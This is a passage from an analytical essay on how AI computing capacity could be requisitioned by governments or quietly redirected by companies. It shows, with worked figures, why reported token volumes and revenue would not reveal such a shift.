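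This move became public because xAI rented the capacity to Anthropic. It added nothing to the country's total, but an analyst who followed only Anthropic's revenue could have mistaken it for new American capacity. If xAI had moved the same chips from its chatbot to its own research, it would have had no rental contract to announce.

### What governments could claim

The main American power is in Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the president to require companies to accept defence-related orders and fill them before others, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Computing time would presumably count as a service. The Act also protects companies from claims for damages if complying delays their other customers, which would remove much of the contractual obstacle. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

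The same law lets the government collect information that outsiders don't have. In October 2023, President Biden relied on it when he ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of very large AI clusters. The reports would not have shown how much of that computing power was in use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the authorities to requisition civilian facilities and equipment after the state declares a mobilisation. Companies have to comply, and the state must compensate them for direct losses. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime and requires organisations to support intelligence work, although it doesn't mention computing capacity.

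The Chinese government may not need either law, because it already controls many operators. According to Yicai, the three state-owned telecom companies have 28% of the market for computing centres. Public clouds have 25% and specialised computing companies 22%, so most of the remaining 25% presumably belongs to local state platforms. These platforms own much of the idle capacity, but their chips are often the hardest to use. The best-run clusters tend to belong to private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials could pressure those companies, but the chips they rent abroad would be harder to reach.

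China is also building a system to find and direct spare capacity. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could monitor computing power nationwide. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that in July the computer scientist Gao Wen said a database updated in real time covered about 70% of the country's computing resources. But he expected the next stage, over five years, to coordinate tasks only within companies or between partners. Moving work freely among providers could take one or two decades.

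In a crisis, officials could telephone a few large companies and wouldn't need the automated network. The database might show them where to find idle chips, but foreign analysts would have only the national totals.

### Inference that nobody reports

Companies can run models for their own purposes without selling the output or reporting it publicly. Redirected chips would most likely go to this internal use, which already takes up a lot of capacity at some companies.

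Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for research and development and the rest to serve users. If the same split held for the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of the year, about 870,000 were for research and development, and OpenAI's revenue would show nothing about how it used them.

Much of that research involves inference, because a model has to generate answers before developers can train it on them. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, generating these answers, called rollouts, took more than 70% of total training time. The proportion at OpenAI could be different, but dividing its chips into "training" and "inference" would still misclassify a lot of work. A chip that produces rollouts could switch to answering users, or to analysing documents for a government, more easily than one in the middle of a large training run.

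Use by employees is also growing. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. For every 1,000 people who use that much, the total is $2.4 million a day. If half of the list price is gross margin and an H100e costs $2 an hour, serving them takes

$$\frac{\$2.4 \text{ million} \times 0.5}{\$2 \times 24} = 25{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

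This would be about 1.4% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The token volume would look much larger. According to Epoch AI, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so $2,400 buys about 40 million. With 25 input tokens for each output token, 1,000 researchers would use about 1 trillion tokens a day, or an eighth of the volume that OpenAI reported for its whole API in October 2025. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's own prices and its researchers' habits may differ.

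Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 2 trillion a day. At DeepSeek's rate of 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, that would take about 4,700 H800s. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would take 47,000, or 2% of the 2.3 million H100e that Meta owned at the end of 2025. Meta publishes no regular token count, so most of this use would not appear in reported figures if the models ran on its own chips. Where employees used another company's models, that company would record the revenue.

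These two examples suggest that staff use involves many tokens but takes up few chips. Research is by far the larger hidden use. It usually isn't clear whether a company's public token count includes either use.

### A hidden move of one-fifth of the chips

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips for serving users, each able to process 20 million tokens an hour at full load. The chips run at 60% utilisation, so the company reports 144 trillion tokens a day. Over the next six months, better software raises each chip's full-load rate to 28 million tokens an hour. This 40% gain is plausible, since the Mooncake system allowed 75% more requests on hardware of the same scale.

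The table compares what would happen if the company kept all its chips on the service with what would happen if it moved 100,000 of them to secret work.

| | At the start | Six months later, no chips moved | Six months later, 20% moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips serving users | 500,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Utilisation of those chips | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Tokens per chip-hour at full load | 20 million | 28 million | 28 million |
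| Reported tokens per day | 144 trillion | 202 trillion | 202 trillion |
| Spare capacity per day | 96 trillion | 134 trillion | 67 trillion |

The company announces 40% growth in both versions. Revenue is also the same because the same customers send the same requests. The smaller fleet handles them by running closer to capacity.

More generally, moving a share *s* of the chips leaves the reported volume at or above its old level if

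$$(1 - s) \times \frac{\text{new utilisation}}{\text{old utilisation}} \times \frac{\text{new rate}}{\text{old rate}} \ge 1$$

For *s* = 20%, the two ratios must multiply to at least 1.25. Better software alone is enough in this example, since even if utilisation stayed at 60%, the company would still report 161 trillion tokens a day, an increase of 12%. An analyst might notice that growth was slower than expected, but would have several ordinary explanations for it. Doubao's growth fell from 100% in one quarter to 50% in the next, and no outsider can tell from this whether ByteDance moved any chips.

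Peak traffic limits how many chips a company can redirect. DeepSeek's busiest period required 1.23 times its average number of servers. With the same traffic pattern, the smaller fleet would be 92% full at its busiest, so it could handle the peak but would have little room for sudden bursts. Customers might notice slower replies or new quotas at peak hours. A company with sharper peaks couldn't redirect as many chips without turning some requests away.

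The redirection might also show up in a company's accounts. If the company reports the cost of serving customers separately from research, and records the secret work as research, its serving costs would fall and its research spending would rise. Outsiders would learn this only after the quarter ended, and the higher gross margin would look like ordinary efficiency. Total spending on computing power and electricity use might hardly change, because the company would still have all 500,000 chips.

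A regular report of the chip-hours used for serving would reveal the shift in capacity, because those hours would fall from 12 million a day to 9.6 million while the token count rose by 40%.
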